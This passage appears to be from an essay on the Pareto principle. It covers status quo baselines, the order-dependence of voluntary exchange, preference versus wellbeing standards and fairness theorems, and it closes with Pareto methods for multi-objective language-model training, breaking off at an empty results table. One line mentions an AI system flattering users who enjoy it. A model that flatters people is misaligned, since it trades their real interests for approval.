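| r = (6, 4, 4) | nothing | q, s, t, u |
| s = (9, 9, 3) | nothing | q, r, t, u |
| t = (4, 6, 5) | u | q, r, s |
| u = (5, 9, 9) | nothing | q, r, s, t |

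The group may adopt u if it starts at q or t, but not if it starts at r or s, even though u would give each person the same life in every case.

This matters most when someone gained an advantage unjustly. Suppose the group was at q until Ana and Ben seized Cleo's land, which moved it to s. The filter would have forbidden the seizure, but once it has happened, the filter also forbids giving the land back. Anyone who hears that a group is about to adopt such a rule therefore has a reason to take what they can beforehand.

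A defender can sensibly answer that courts should return stolen property before anyone applies the filter, but somebody then has to decide which holdings are legitimate, and the Pareto comparison can't be used to decide that. Returning stolen property also wouldn't remove advantages that were legal when people acquired them, such as those from slaveholding.

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) recounts an example that might justify giving the status quo, s′, special standing. Of nine voters, three rank the options a-s′-b-c, four rank them c-s′-a-b, and two rank them b-s′-c-a. Plurality voting elects c, with four first places, although five of the nine prefer s′ to c. This is a good argument against adopting a change that most people dislike, but it gives little support to the filter, because s′ beats each of the other options by a majority and ordinary pairwise voting would keep it without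 any special standing. People also make plans around existing arrangements and know more about them than about untried ones. Those are reasons to require a clear benefit before changing anything, which is a much weaker condition than requiring that no one lose.

### Which baseline should count

The present state is the easiest baseline to observe, but it may not last. Suppose the well that Ana, Ben and Cleo share is running dry, and that if they do nothing they will fall from q to (2, 2, 2) within a year. Option s leaves Cleo worse off by 1 than she is now, but better off by 1 than she would be at (2, 2, 2). With (2, 2, 2) as the baseline, s therefore passes the filter, as does every other option on the list. Real groups face this too. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), a study of decisions by consensus, points out that a failure to agree can be harmful and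 need not leave existing arrangements unchanged.

The expected state is the better guide to how a decision affects Cleo, but it depends on a forecast, and people who want s have a reason to make a pessimistic one. Threats can also change the expected state. If Ana can credibly threaten to poison the well unless the others hand over their savings, paying her makes everyone better off than in the state they would otherwise expect. To exclude that case, the group has to say that Ana has no right to poison the well, which puts a moral judgment into the baseline.

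Others would start from a fair state, even a hypothetical one. Suppose Ana has all 100 units of food and Ben has none. Using the present state as the baseline rules out every transfer from Ana to Ben. If the baseline is instead 50 units each, the rule no longer protects Ana's extra 50 units. Defining the baseline in units of food avoids comparing Ana's wellbeing with Ben's, but someone still has to decide whether an equal division is fair, for instance if Ana grew the food. The rule also loses much of its original appeal, because Ana will be worse off than she is today. The judgment about fairness now determines most of the result, and the Pareto comparison governs only the trades that follow.

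A group must also decide when to update its baseline. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) studies players who take turns either staying at an outcome or moving to another one. If one player stays and the next moves away, the outcome that the first player endorsed becomes the new baseline for judging harm. Players who follow this rule end up cooperating in the two-person prisoners' dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Most discussions of the Pareto filter assume instead that the baseline moves each time the group adopts a change, and this assumption makes the order of changes so important.

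### Two orders, two results

Suppose the group starts at q and considers one proposal at a time. If t comes first, everyone's level changes like this:

(4, 4, 4) → (4, 6, 5) → (5, 9, 9).

If r comes first, the group moves to (6, 4, 4) and stays there. The filter now blocks u, because Ana would fall from 6 to 5. Every step in both sequences is a Pareto improvement, yet the order determines whether Ben and Cleo end up with 9 each or 4 each, while Ana's result differs by only 1. By Sen's method of partial comparison, u is better than r as long as a unit of Ana's wellbeing counts for less than ten times a unit of anyone else's.

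Both sequences end at an option that nothing on the list dominates, as any such sequence must if the group keeps considering every proposal. Each new state dominates all the earlier ones, so the group can never return to a state it has left. Because the list is finite, the group must eventually stop, and it can stop only where no Pareto improvement remains. The filter therefore guarantees a Pareto-optimal result but does not determine which one.

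The group could avoid getting stuck at r by continuing to measure harm from q. Since u dominates q, the move from r to u would then be acceptable. But r also dominates q, so the group could move back from u to r, which would take 5 from Ben and 5 from Cleo. Nobody could rely on keeping a gain, and the group might go back and forth indefinitely. A fixed baseline also protects people less as they grow richer. If harm were measured against the living standards of 1800, a policy that halved many people's incomes today could still count as harming no one.

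### Barter away from equilibrium prices

Economists have studied this kind of path dependence since 1881, when Edgeworth described two people who barter as long as both can gain. They stop on what he called the *contract curve*, the set of divisions from which no exchange would benefit both. In *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process* (1989, first published in 1962), Uzawa credits Edgeworth with showing that where they stop depends on both what each had at first and the path of their bargains.

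Suppose Ana has 36 loaves and 4 bottles of wine, and Ben has 4 loaves and 36 bottles. Each ranks bundles by multiplying loaves by bottles, so both start with a score of 144. The contract curve consists of the divisions in which each person has as many loaves as bottles.

| First trade | Second trade | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of Ana's loaves for 2 bottles | 11 loaves for 11 bottles | 17 of each | 23 of each |
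| 2 of Ana's loaves for 8 bottles | 11 loaves for 11 bottles | 23 of each | 17 of each |
| 16 loaves for 16 bottles | none | 20 of each | 20 of each |

Both people gain from every trade in the table. In the first row, for example, Ana goes from 144 to 168 and then to 289. Depending on the trades they make, she could end with anything from 12 of each good to 28 of each.

Uzawa contrasts this with Léon Walras's account of markets, in which nobody trades until prices reach the level where supply equals demand. What people start with then determines the result. In the example, the price would be one bottle per loaf, and Ana and Ben would have 20 of each. Foley argues that real traders can discover that price only by trading at other prices first, so people with the same tastes and the same initial goods may end up with different amounts. Axtell (2005) likewise finds that decentralized exchange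 always converges, but that the result depends on the sequence of trades and the distribution of wealth changes along the way.

Proofs that barter reaches an optimum typically rest on assumptions like those in *Decentralized pure exchange processes on networks* (Cassese and Pin, 2024). The total quantity of each good stays fixed, some trade takes place whenever two people would swap goods at different rates, and no trade makes anyone worse off. The sum of everyone's satisfaction, in any units, then rises with every trade. Because the goods are limited, the sum cannot rise forever, and it stops rising only when no beneficial trade is left.

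Dognini (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Tâtonnement Processes and the Attraction Principle*, replaces the fixed path with a random one. ("Non-tâtonnement" means that people trade before prices reach equilibrium.) With two people and two goods, the process reaches a Pareto optimum with probability 1 under three main assumptions:

- Each price comes from a fixed probability distribution, restricted to the prices at which both people would gain.
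- At each price, they trade until at least one of them has no wish to trade more.
- As they trade, the rate at which each would swap the goods moves closer to the going price.

Dognini also simulates the exchange in the table, with all quantities divided by ten. The equal division is the average result, but when people trade as much as they can at each price, the results cluster on either side of it rather than at it. This may be because the first trade can settle most of the division. If the first price is a third of a bottle per loaf, Ana sells 12 loaves for 4 bottles. Ben then has 16 loaves and 32 bottles and won't accept anything worse, so Ana can no longer end with as many as 18 of each.

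Cassese and Pin remove this arbitrariness by having traders split every gain in satisfaction equally. This rule fully determines the path, but they acknowledge that it requires comparing different people's satisfaction, so the end point depends on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. Who can trade with whom also affects the final division.

### When small groups get stuck

Voluntary trade can also stop too early if people deal only in pairs. Goldman and Starr (1982), in *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, give an example with three traders and three goods:

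| Trader | Has one unit each of | Value of bread | Value of wine | Value of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bread, wine | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | wine, cheese | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | cheese, bread | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ana would like Cleo's bread, but Cleo doesn't want Ana's wine. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no two of them will trade. But if Ana gives her wine to Ben, Ben gives his cheese to Cleo, and Cleo gives her bread to Ana, each gives up something worth 1 and receives something worth 2.

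Goldman and Starr describe two conditions under which trade in pairs is enough. One is that everybody holds some of the same good, which then works like money. If all three traders had coins worth 1 each, Ana could buy Cleo's bread for a coin and a half, Ben could buy Ana's wine at that price, and Cleo could buy Ben's cheese. Both parties would gain from every sale. The other is that one trader holds some of every good and can act as an intermediary. Most proposals before a legislature or a club involve no such common currency, so deals between two members are less likely to be enough.

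Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, examines the related claim that people will bargain their way to an optimal use of resources if ownership is clear and bargaining is free. Lü assumes a finite number of indivisible things and people who are never indifferent between two bundles. The final distribution depends on the initial one even when there is only one object. If everyone wants it, its owner keeps it, because nobody else has anything to offer in return. Two-person swaps can also stop short of an optimum, as in Goldman and Starr's example. Lü proves that the group always reaches an optimum if it can make "ideal exchanges", in which any number of people move together to any distribution that dominates the current one. He grants that this is almost true by definition. The difficult part is the assumption that people will find every such exchange and agree to it.

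Even where small trades lead to an optimum, they cannot always reach every improvement on the starting allocation. *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) considers people who each own a house on a line, such as a street. Each person has a favorite spot and likes houses less the further they are from it in either direction. Swaps that benefit both parties always end at a Pareto optimal allocation, but in some cases an allocation dominates the original one and no sequence of such swaps leads to it.

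### Packages, lotteries and plans

The most direct remedy is to combine changes into a package. The three-way exchange of bread, wine and cheese is an example, and a group stuck at r could combine u with a payment that covers Ana's loss of 1. But a package needs everyone's agreement at once, so each additional member is another person who can stop it. Someone with an unjust advantage also gives it up only if paid, so if Ana and Ben hold Cleo's land, Cleo has to buy it back.

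A second remedy is to accept a temporary loss. In a variation on Lü's example, a trader pays $20 for something she values less than the money and then swaps it for something she values more. Everyone is better off at the end, but a filter applied to each step would have blocked the purchase. She also risks a loss if the person she plans to swap with changes their mind after she has paid. *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange* (Ghosal and Porter, 2010) studies "cautious" traders who avoid this risk. They know their forecasts may be wrong, so they accept only trades that don't leave them worse off immediately. If random pairs keep meeting and making random proposals, such traders approach a state that no pair can improve on. The proof requires every kind of trade to keep a minimum chance of being proposed. If the chance of an acceptable proposal shrinks fast enough, trade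 may never happen.

Random order prevents anyone from choosing the agenda. If the group at q considers r, t and u in an order drawn by lot, whichever comes first will pass. The group ends at r if r comes first, and at u otherwise. This is fairer than letting Ana set the agenda, but it still leaves Ben and Cleo at 4 a third of the time. Ana could also rig the lottery by submitting nine slightly different versions of r, because one of them would come first 82 percent of the time.

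The group could instead agree in advance to take up t before r. But choosing a sequence amounts to choosing its result, as de Jasay said about decision rules. Ana does better if r comes first, while Ben and Cleo do better if t does, so the Pareto ordering doesn't rank the two sequences. Buchanan's idea of settling the rules before people know whom the rules will favor might help.

### Why people who look ahead refuse small gains

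Ben and Cleo lose nothing when the group moves from q to r. But if they expect u to come up later, they have good reason to object, because adopting r would prevent each of them from gaining 5. An official who checks only the immediate effects of r would approve it over their objection, while one who measures harm against u, the state expected without r, would reject it.

If the group relies on consent, foresight also gives people a reason to bargain. From q, Ana gains only 1 from u, while Ben and Cleo gain 10 between them. If they can transfer wellbeing one for one, they could give her up to 10 and be no worse off than at q, so she may refuse u until they make an offer. She would be in a stronger position if the group had already adopted r, because refusing would then leave her with 6 instead of 4. Ana therefore has a reason to push for r early, and the others have a reason to resist it.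 If nobody concedes, the group stays at q, even though three available options dominate it.

People may even refuse changes that benefit everyone this year. Suppose a change is worth 2 to Ana and 2 to Ben now. Next year it will either be worth 2 to each of them again or, with equal probability, cost Ana 7 while still being worth 1 to Ben. In the second case, Ben would veto its repeal. Over the two years Ana expects

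2 + ½ × 2 − ½ × 7 = −0.5,

so she refuses. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, analyze bargaining of this kind, in which preferences change over time and each agreement becomes the next status quo. Players disagree more often than they would if past agreements had no effect on the status quo. Under certain conditions they never agree on anything, and this can happen even when their preferences are almost identical, provided they are patient enough. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) describes a similar incentive in dividing a surplus. If a larger share today also improves a player's position in later negotiations, a player who faces a flexible opponent has a reason to demand everything instead of half.

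Ana would accept the change if it expired after a year, because Ben could not then hold her to it. Expiry dates would also help with r, because the group would return to q and could then adopt u. But they are useless for something lasting, such as a bridge, and every renewal gives somebody another chance to hold out.

The Antarctic Treaty countries make decisions by consensus, and any party with decision-making rights can block a measure. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals the countries had submitted since 1991. The countries adopted 80 percent of proposals to revise existing arrangements when first submitted, but only 38 percent of proposals for new ones. In 2025, for instance, they adopted a revised plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species. A veto that favors existing arrangements would produce such a difference.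 But many revisions are probably routine, so the difference may overstate the advantage of already being in place.

Foresight can also lead people to consent to losses. In one of van Elteren and Kleshnina's models, two members take turns making proposals, and each proposal that passes moves an amount x from the other member to the proposer. A veto costs 0.5 and ends all useful cooperation. Someone who thinks only about the present accepts a loss of up to 0.5. Someone who looks ahead expects to be the proposer next time. If each round counts for 80 percent as much as the one before, accepting is worth

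−x + 0.8x − 0.64x + … = −x/1.8,

so this person accepts a loss of up to 0.9. The threat has to be believable, and it may not be if a proposer could respond to a veto by simply asking for less. Where it is believable, a group can pass one unanimous decision after another, each of which hurts somebody at the time, and its minutes will record only that nobody objected.

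## Whether "better off" means preferred or better for the person

People may accept a loss because refusing would be worse for them. Even when nobody is threatening them, they may welcome a change that is bad for them, because what a person prefers can differ from what is good for that person. The Pareto comparison therefore has two versions, one based on preferences and one on wellbeing, and writers often switch between them without saying so. The levels in q, r, s and t measure wellbeing, while the theorems of Sen and Weymark are about preferences.

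On the *preference standard*, x dominates y if nobody prefers y to x and somebody prefers x to y. On the *wellbeing standard*, x dominates y if nobody's life goes worse in x than in y and somebody's goes better.

Mongin (2015) points out in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that welfare economists long obscured the difference between what a person prefers and what is better for them, and that in 1957 Graaff defined a person's welfare as identical with their preferences. John Broome, quoted in *Pareto principle*, called the usual principle "an ill-begotten hybrid". He thought one could link people's preferences with what should happen, as democracy does, or link each person's good with the general good, but not link people's preferences with the general good.

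### When people prefer what is worse for them

Suppose Cleo prefers the village's old well to a new one because the water tastes better, and doesn't know that it contains arsenic. Closing the old well would make Cleo worse off by the preference standard, so a Pareto filter would keep it open. Many people who favor the preference standard would count only the preferences Cleo would have if she knew the facts.

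Knowing the facts is often not enough to cure an addiction. Mongin's example is a smoker who prefers to go on smoking although stopping would be better for them on the whole, even allowing for the frustration of giving up. Many smokers also wish they didn't want cigarettes, so it is unclear which of their preferences should count.

Preferences can also adapt to deprivation. A girl who has never had a chance of schooling may learn not to want it, since wanting it would only make her unhappy. Sen has often argued that very poor people come to want less in this way. On the preference standard, a government that closes the only school she could attend does not make her worse off. The standard therefore makes it easiest to take things from the people who have the least, because they have learned to expect little. The wellbeing standard does better here only if wellbeing means more than contentment,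 because she may be content.

Self-sacrifice is different because it involves no mistake. Ana prefers to give Ben a kidney, knowing that her health will suffer. On the preference standard, the gift is a Pareto improvement. On the wellbeing standard, Ana loses, so a filter would forbid the gift, and a rule meant to protect her would overrule a choice she fully understands. One can reply that saving a friend makes Ana's life go better for her. But if we say that about everything people prefer, the two standards become the same and the smoker is no longer making a mistake.

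### A bet that both people expect to win

Ana thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.2. Each stakes 10. Ana takes both stakes if it rains, and Ben takes them if it doesn't. Each expects to gain

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

Two people together expect to gain 12 from a bet that can only move 10 from one of them to the other. Both prefer to bet, so the bet is a Pareto improvement if "better off" means preferred, even though one of them must lose.

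Mongin uses the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people agree about what to do but for contradictory reasons. In his main example, a poor, traditional country is offered a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin argues that an outsider shouldn't fund the bridge just because everyone wants it, since a preference is not in itself a reason and the outsider can't accept both groups' reasons at once. The bridge may still be a good idea, but anyone who thinks so must side with one of the groups. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a grimmer case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

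Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some citizens want only the first effect and others only the second, but each group cares more about the effect it likes, so all support the bridge. Mongin thinks this unanimity is spurious too. That seems to go too far, because when three voters pass two projects together because each likes a different part of the package, nobody has made a mistake and everybody gets a result they prefer. The rain bet, by contrast, is suspect because at least one person's estimate of the probability must be wrong.

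### A belief that would justify the trade for everyone

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) build their test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* on this distinction. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, they gain by swapping fruit, and nobody can call either taste incorrect. A bet on the price of oil can have the same mathematics, but the bettors' beliefs cannot both be right.

Under their definition, one option *No-Betting-Pareto dominates* another if it meets two conditions:

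- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities under which all of them would still prefer it.

The rain bet fails the second condition. If the probability of rain is p, Ana's expected gain is 10 × (2p − 1) and Ben's expected loss is the same amount, so no value of p gives both of them an expected gain.

The test does allow people with different beliefs to share risks. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30 percent. He supplies the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain $800,000. Any probability above one in six would justify the deal for both of them, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement. An earlier principle,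 which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed with Dov Samet in 2004, applied only where people agreed on the relevant probabilities, so it would not have covered this deal.

An observer can apply the newer test without knowing what anyone believes. But the probabilities that justify a trade may be ones that nobody holds. In another of their examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 and can invest it in a project with these results:

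| State of the world | Abigail gets | Bart gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. The project passes because both would invest if the three states were equally likely, even though both are sure that state 3 won't happen. Gilboa and colleagues answer that people who disagree so completely may both be wrong. They admit, though, that adding a far-fetched state in which everybody enjoys eternal bliss could rescue any bet. The project would fail a stricter rule that allowed only mixtures of the beliefs people actually hold. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also suggest that the original definition may be too narrow for people who don't assign exact probabilities.

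A shared belief can also be wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white, and Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private, then put it back. Both draw white. They will both win a prize if the number of white balls drawn is even, and someone offers to change the rule so that they win if it is odd. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, so the total is probably one, and each puts the chance of an odd number at 90 percent. They both want the change and hold the same belief, so it passes the no-betting test. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so Ana and Ben will lose the prize if the rule changes. If they had first told each other what they drew, both would have refused. Consent is therefore better evidence when people have pooled what they know.

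### Before and after the outcome is known

An *ex ante* judgment compares what people can expect before the uncertainty resolves, while an *ex post* judgment compares how they actually fare. The rain bet is an improvement ex ante by Ana's and Ben's own beliefs, but it cannot be one ex post.

Requiring that nobody lose ex post would also rule out insurance. Suppose a flood will destroy either Ana's crop or Ben's, with equal probability, and the other crop will be worth 100. If they agree to share, each gets 50 for certain. Both prefer this if they dislike risk, but the one whose crop survives ends up 50 worse off than without the agreement.

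Some welfare economists, such as Peter Hammond, take a middle position. They respect people's preferences among final outcomes but let the observer supply the probabilities. On this view, sharing the crop is an improvement, but the rain bet is not, whatever probabilities the observer uses. Mongin objects that this approach leaves open where the observer's probabilities should come from. He also finds merit in the complaint that no outcome is really final. Ben's 50 is a gamble on what it will buy next year, so the line between "before" and "after" is partly arbitrary.

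The timing of the judgment matters most in large groups. Suppose a vaccine gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of a severe reaction, and everyone knows this and still wants it. The vaccine is a Pareto improvement ex ante, but there is a 63 percent chance that it will hurt at least one person and so fail the test ex post. A filter based on expectations would therefore allow far more changes than one based on results, though it offers little to the person who has the reaction.

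### One book and two readers

Preferences often concern other people's lives. In 1970 Sen illustrated the trouble this causes with an example about one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude disapproves of the book and would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more.

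| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

A liberal might say that what people read is their own business. Prude's preference should then decide between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is better. Lewd's preference should decide between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, so Lewd reading it is better. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which makes Prude reading it better by the Pareto principle. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, and Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

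A Pareto filter gives opposite answers depending on which preferences count:

| Change | All preferences count | Only preferences about one's own reading count |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd picks up the unread book | blocked by Prude | allowed |
| Lewd hands the book to Prude, who must read it | allowed | blocked by both |

If all preferences count, even something as private as reading in bed can make someone else worse off. Rothbard could ignore Prude's disgust because Prude does not show it by making a choice of his own, but someone who wants to protect everybody's preferences cannot ignore it on those grounds.

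Gibbard suggested letting people give up their rights by agreement, so Lewd may promise not to read the book if Prude promises to read it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution as the more liberal one. The agreement may be hard to carry out, because Prude would rather nobody read the book and has a reason to stop reading as soon as Lewd has given up the book.

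Chang also considers a bystander, a liberal who dislikes the whole bargain. If Prude's and Lewd's preferences about each other count, it is hard to see why the bystander's preference about the two of them shouldn't. But if it does, the bargain is no longer a Pareto improvement, and in a country of millions somebody will object to almost any change. Excluding all preferences about other people is also unattractive, because it would exclude Ana's wish that Ben not go hungry. On the wellbeing standard, Prude's disapproval matters only if it makes his own life worse, as it might if the thought of Lewd's reading kept him awake.

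### People who choose inconsistently

Sometimes a person's choices don't reveal a single preference. On Monday, Ben picks fruit over cake for Friday's lunch, but on Friday he picks cake over fruit. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious way to judge what is better for such a person. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. By this standard, neither lunch is better for Ben, because he sometimes chooses fruit over cake and sometimes cake over fruit.

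This ranking cannot be circular. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, but people do choose something. Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion ranks more pairs without overruling a choice.

Requiring a clear gain for everybody leaves more pairs unranked. In the coin-toss model of ten people, it lowers the chance that one of two options dominates the other from 0.2 to 0.07 percent if each person has only a 90 percent chance of choosing consistently between them. Ignoring anyone whose choices conflict would recover the lost pairs, but dominance would then require only that nobody clearly loses. Such a rule can rank options in a circle, as it did when some of Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's possible lives were unranked.

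The criterion also doesn't detect mistakes that a person makes consistently. It detects the conflict when a smoker buys cigarettes on some days and pays to have them locked away on others. But Cleo always chooses the old well, which has arsenic in it, so by this criterion that well is better for her. Analysts can refine the ranking by excluding choices they have independent reason to think were mistakes, but then they are judging which choices to trust.

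### Whose judgment decides

The strongest argument for the preference standard is that people usually know their own lives better than officials do, and have a claim to run them even when they don't. The standard is also easier to check than the alternative, because a group can ask its members what they prefer, though their answers are imperfect evidence. Mongin notes that a candidate can win every vote without being everyone's favorite, because some people vote strategically. Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, adds that people sometimes refuse what they would prefer because they think it wrong, so consent and preference can differ in either direction.

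The wellbeing standard avoids approving a change merely because people have misunderstood it, but somebody has to judge what makes a life go well and how the change affects it. Bernheim grants that defining welfare as wellbeing is intuitively appealing, but he prefers to define it by choice because he sees serious conceptual difficulties both in measuring wellbeing directly and in inferring it from behavior. The standard also carries a political danger, since a ruler who is allowed to overrule people for their own good can call almost any imposition a Pareto improvement.

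Few societies follow either standard completely. Mongin quotes Paul Samuelson's observation that the law doesn't let even sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best, or sell themselves in order to consume more now.

The preference standard works best when people understand a change and can refuse it, as Ana can with her kidney. It is much weaker when whoever proposes the change knows more than the people who consent, or has shaped what they want, as when an AI system flatters users who enjoy it. A group could require changes to meet both standards, but it would then have to forbid Ana's gift and leave Cleo's well open.

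### Fairness at everyone's expense

Some people reject both standards as complete guides because they think other things matter too, such as whether a punishment fits the crime. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a theorem they published in 2001 against this view. The theorem applies to methods that score every possible state of the world. If the score depends on anything besides people's utilities, and changes smoothly with the amount of some good that everyone likes, the method must sometimes give one state a higher score than another that everyone prefers.

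Chang recounts an example of Sen's that shows how the proof works. In state y, a government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In state z, it lets the poor person torture the rich one and enjoy it. Suppose each person's utility is the same in both states. Most people still think y is better, so they give it a higher score. Now give both people in z a little extra money, but too little to raise z's score to y's. Both people now prefer z, but the method still ranks y higher. The same steps work for any consideration other than utility, because a small enough gain for everybody never outweighs it.

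Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accepted the theorem but objected that it covers only one society with one fixed set of preferences. In social choice theory, *welfarism* also requires the same ranking of utilities in every possible society, and extending the result that far takes further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose. People who want punishments to fit crimes want this within their own society, so the theorem applies to them.

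Chang gave a more damaging reply in 2000. Fairness could be a right that people may waive, and if everyone prefers the unfair option, everyone waives it. Fairness then decides only between options that the Pareto comparison leaves unranked. Such a ranking never violates the Pareto principle, but it lacks the smoothness that the theorem assumes. Suppose a reform benefits everybody, one person by only a penny. Kaplow and Shavell found it odd that fairness should start to matter if the reform is changed so that this person loses a penny instead. Chang answers that only the second reform sacrifices someone for the benefit of others, which is a difference in kind. Supporters of a Pareto filter can hardly object to the jump, since their own rule allows a move that leaves Cleo at 4 and blocks one that leaves her at 3.99.

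The conflict may also be rare on the preference standard. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's utility. Chang points out that one person who always prefers the fair option is then enough to stop the unfair one from Pareto-dominating it. On the wellbeing standard, that person's preference doesn't prevent this, because the unfair option could still improve their life. The charge that fairness can hurt everyone is therefore more serious on the wellbeing standard.

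Even there, the theorem doesn't settle whether fairness or welfare should give way. Coleman regards the central argument of Kaplow and Shavell's *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) as a tautology. If welfare consists of what people prefer, and fairness is by definition something that matters whether or not they prefer it, then pursuing either will sometimes mean less of the other.

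## What happens when AI training uses Pareto rules

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a *reward model* that scores responses, and adjust the language model until its responses score higher. Developers who want several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, may use a separate reward model for each. The scores can conflict, since refusing to answer a question is often harmless but unhelpful. Several research groups have tried to handle the conflict with Pareto rules, usually with each quality taking the place of a voter.

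### Objectives in place of people

An update that raises the average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness is a Pareto improvement for those two objectives. It may still make some people worse off, because each score is an average over many questions and users. The main moral reason for a Pareto filter is that nobody should bear a loss for the benefit of others. That reason doesn't apply to objectives, because an objective such as humor isn't harmed when its score falls. Developers still have a practical reason to use the filter, because they may not know how much harmlessness to give up for a gain in helpfulness, and they don't have to decide while both scores are rising.

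AI training also has few objectives, so one option dominates another far more often than when a large group of people must agree, and a Pareto rule is much less likely to block every change.

### Finding an update that improves every score

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of a score lists how fast the score rises as each parameter increases. We can find a small update's effect on the score by multiplying each parameter's change by its entry in the gradient and adding the results.

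Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. Their average is (1.5, 1). An update in that direction raises helpfulness at a rate of 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 7 but lowers harmlessness at a rate of 0.5.

Multiple-gradient descent avoids this by choosing nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. In the example, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the sum is (0, 1), which raises both scores at a rate of 1. Whenever the shortest sum is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective. If some objective did not gain, shifting a little weight to its gradient would make the sum shorter.

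Training repeats this step until the shortest sum is zero. The model is then at a *Pareto stationary point*, where no small update improves every score. For example, if the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), weights of one-third and two-thirds cancel them, and any small update that raises one score lowers the other.

A Pareto stationary point is not always Pareto optimal. The gradients describe only small changes, so very different parameters might still dominate the current ones. A single zero gradient is also enough to stop training, because the method can put all the weight on that objective. If helpfulness is at a flat spot, the method stops even when harmlessness could keep rising without immediately reducing helpfulness. Similarly, one indifferent person can prevent a ranking under the weak Pareto principle.

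Multiple-gradient descent takes a lot of computation for large models. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) estimates that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, finding the weights takes about a trillion operations per step. The paper's method, PAMA, needs about ten. It replaces each gradient with one number, the *advantage*, which measures how much better a piece of text is than expected on that objective, and it sets negative advantages to zero. The shortest combination is then the smallest advantage. If the advantages are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the result is 0.2. If the text is worse than expected on either objective, the result is zero and the formula gives no update. This is close to applying a Pareto filter to each piece of text.

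He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point if the gradients change smoothly, the rewards are bounded and the steps are small enough. They describe this as a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That description is stronger than what they prove, because they also say that stationarity is only a necessary condition for Pareto optimality.

In tests on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum and an approximate version of multiple-gradient descent. In one test, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews that were both positive and long. A reader who wants a short, frank review is worse off after such training, even though the reviews score higher on both positivity and length.

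### Accepting losses during training

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which avoid every conflict stop too early. Reaching a much better model may require letting one score fall before all of them can rise. The usual objection to a temporary loss is that the promised gain may never come. That objection is much weaker in training, since normally nobody has to use the intermediate versions of the model.

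Their method, Pareto-lenient consensus, discounts a loss on one objective when the other objectives gain on balance. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weight, and a piece of text has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. In a weighted sum, the two cancel. At the setting Tan and colleagues list for their experiments, the loss counts for only 24 percent of its size, so training reinforces the text. Because the discount depends on how much the other objectives gain and not on how large the loss is, training would reinforce the text even if the loss were four times the gain.

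The method doesn't require the loss to be temporary. The proof that training settles down assumes that advantages shrink toward zero, which makes the discount disappear, but Tan and colleagues concede that the discount might stay active for a long time in noisy training. Their proof that the method escapes from a stalled point assumes that the weighted total of the scores curves upward in the direction the winning objectives favor. This comes close to assuming that accepting the loss leads to a higher total. Even with that assumption, the proof shows only that the total rises, not that the score that fell recovers.

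The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be helpful and harmless. Another AI model then graded its answers from 0 to 10:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
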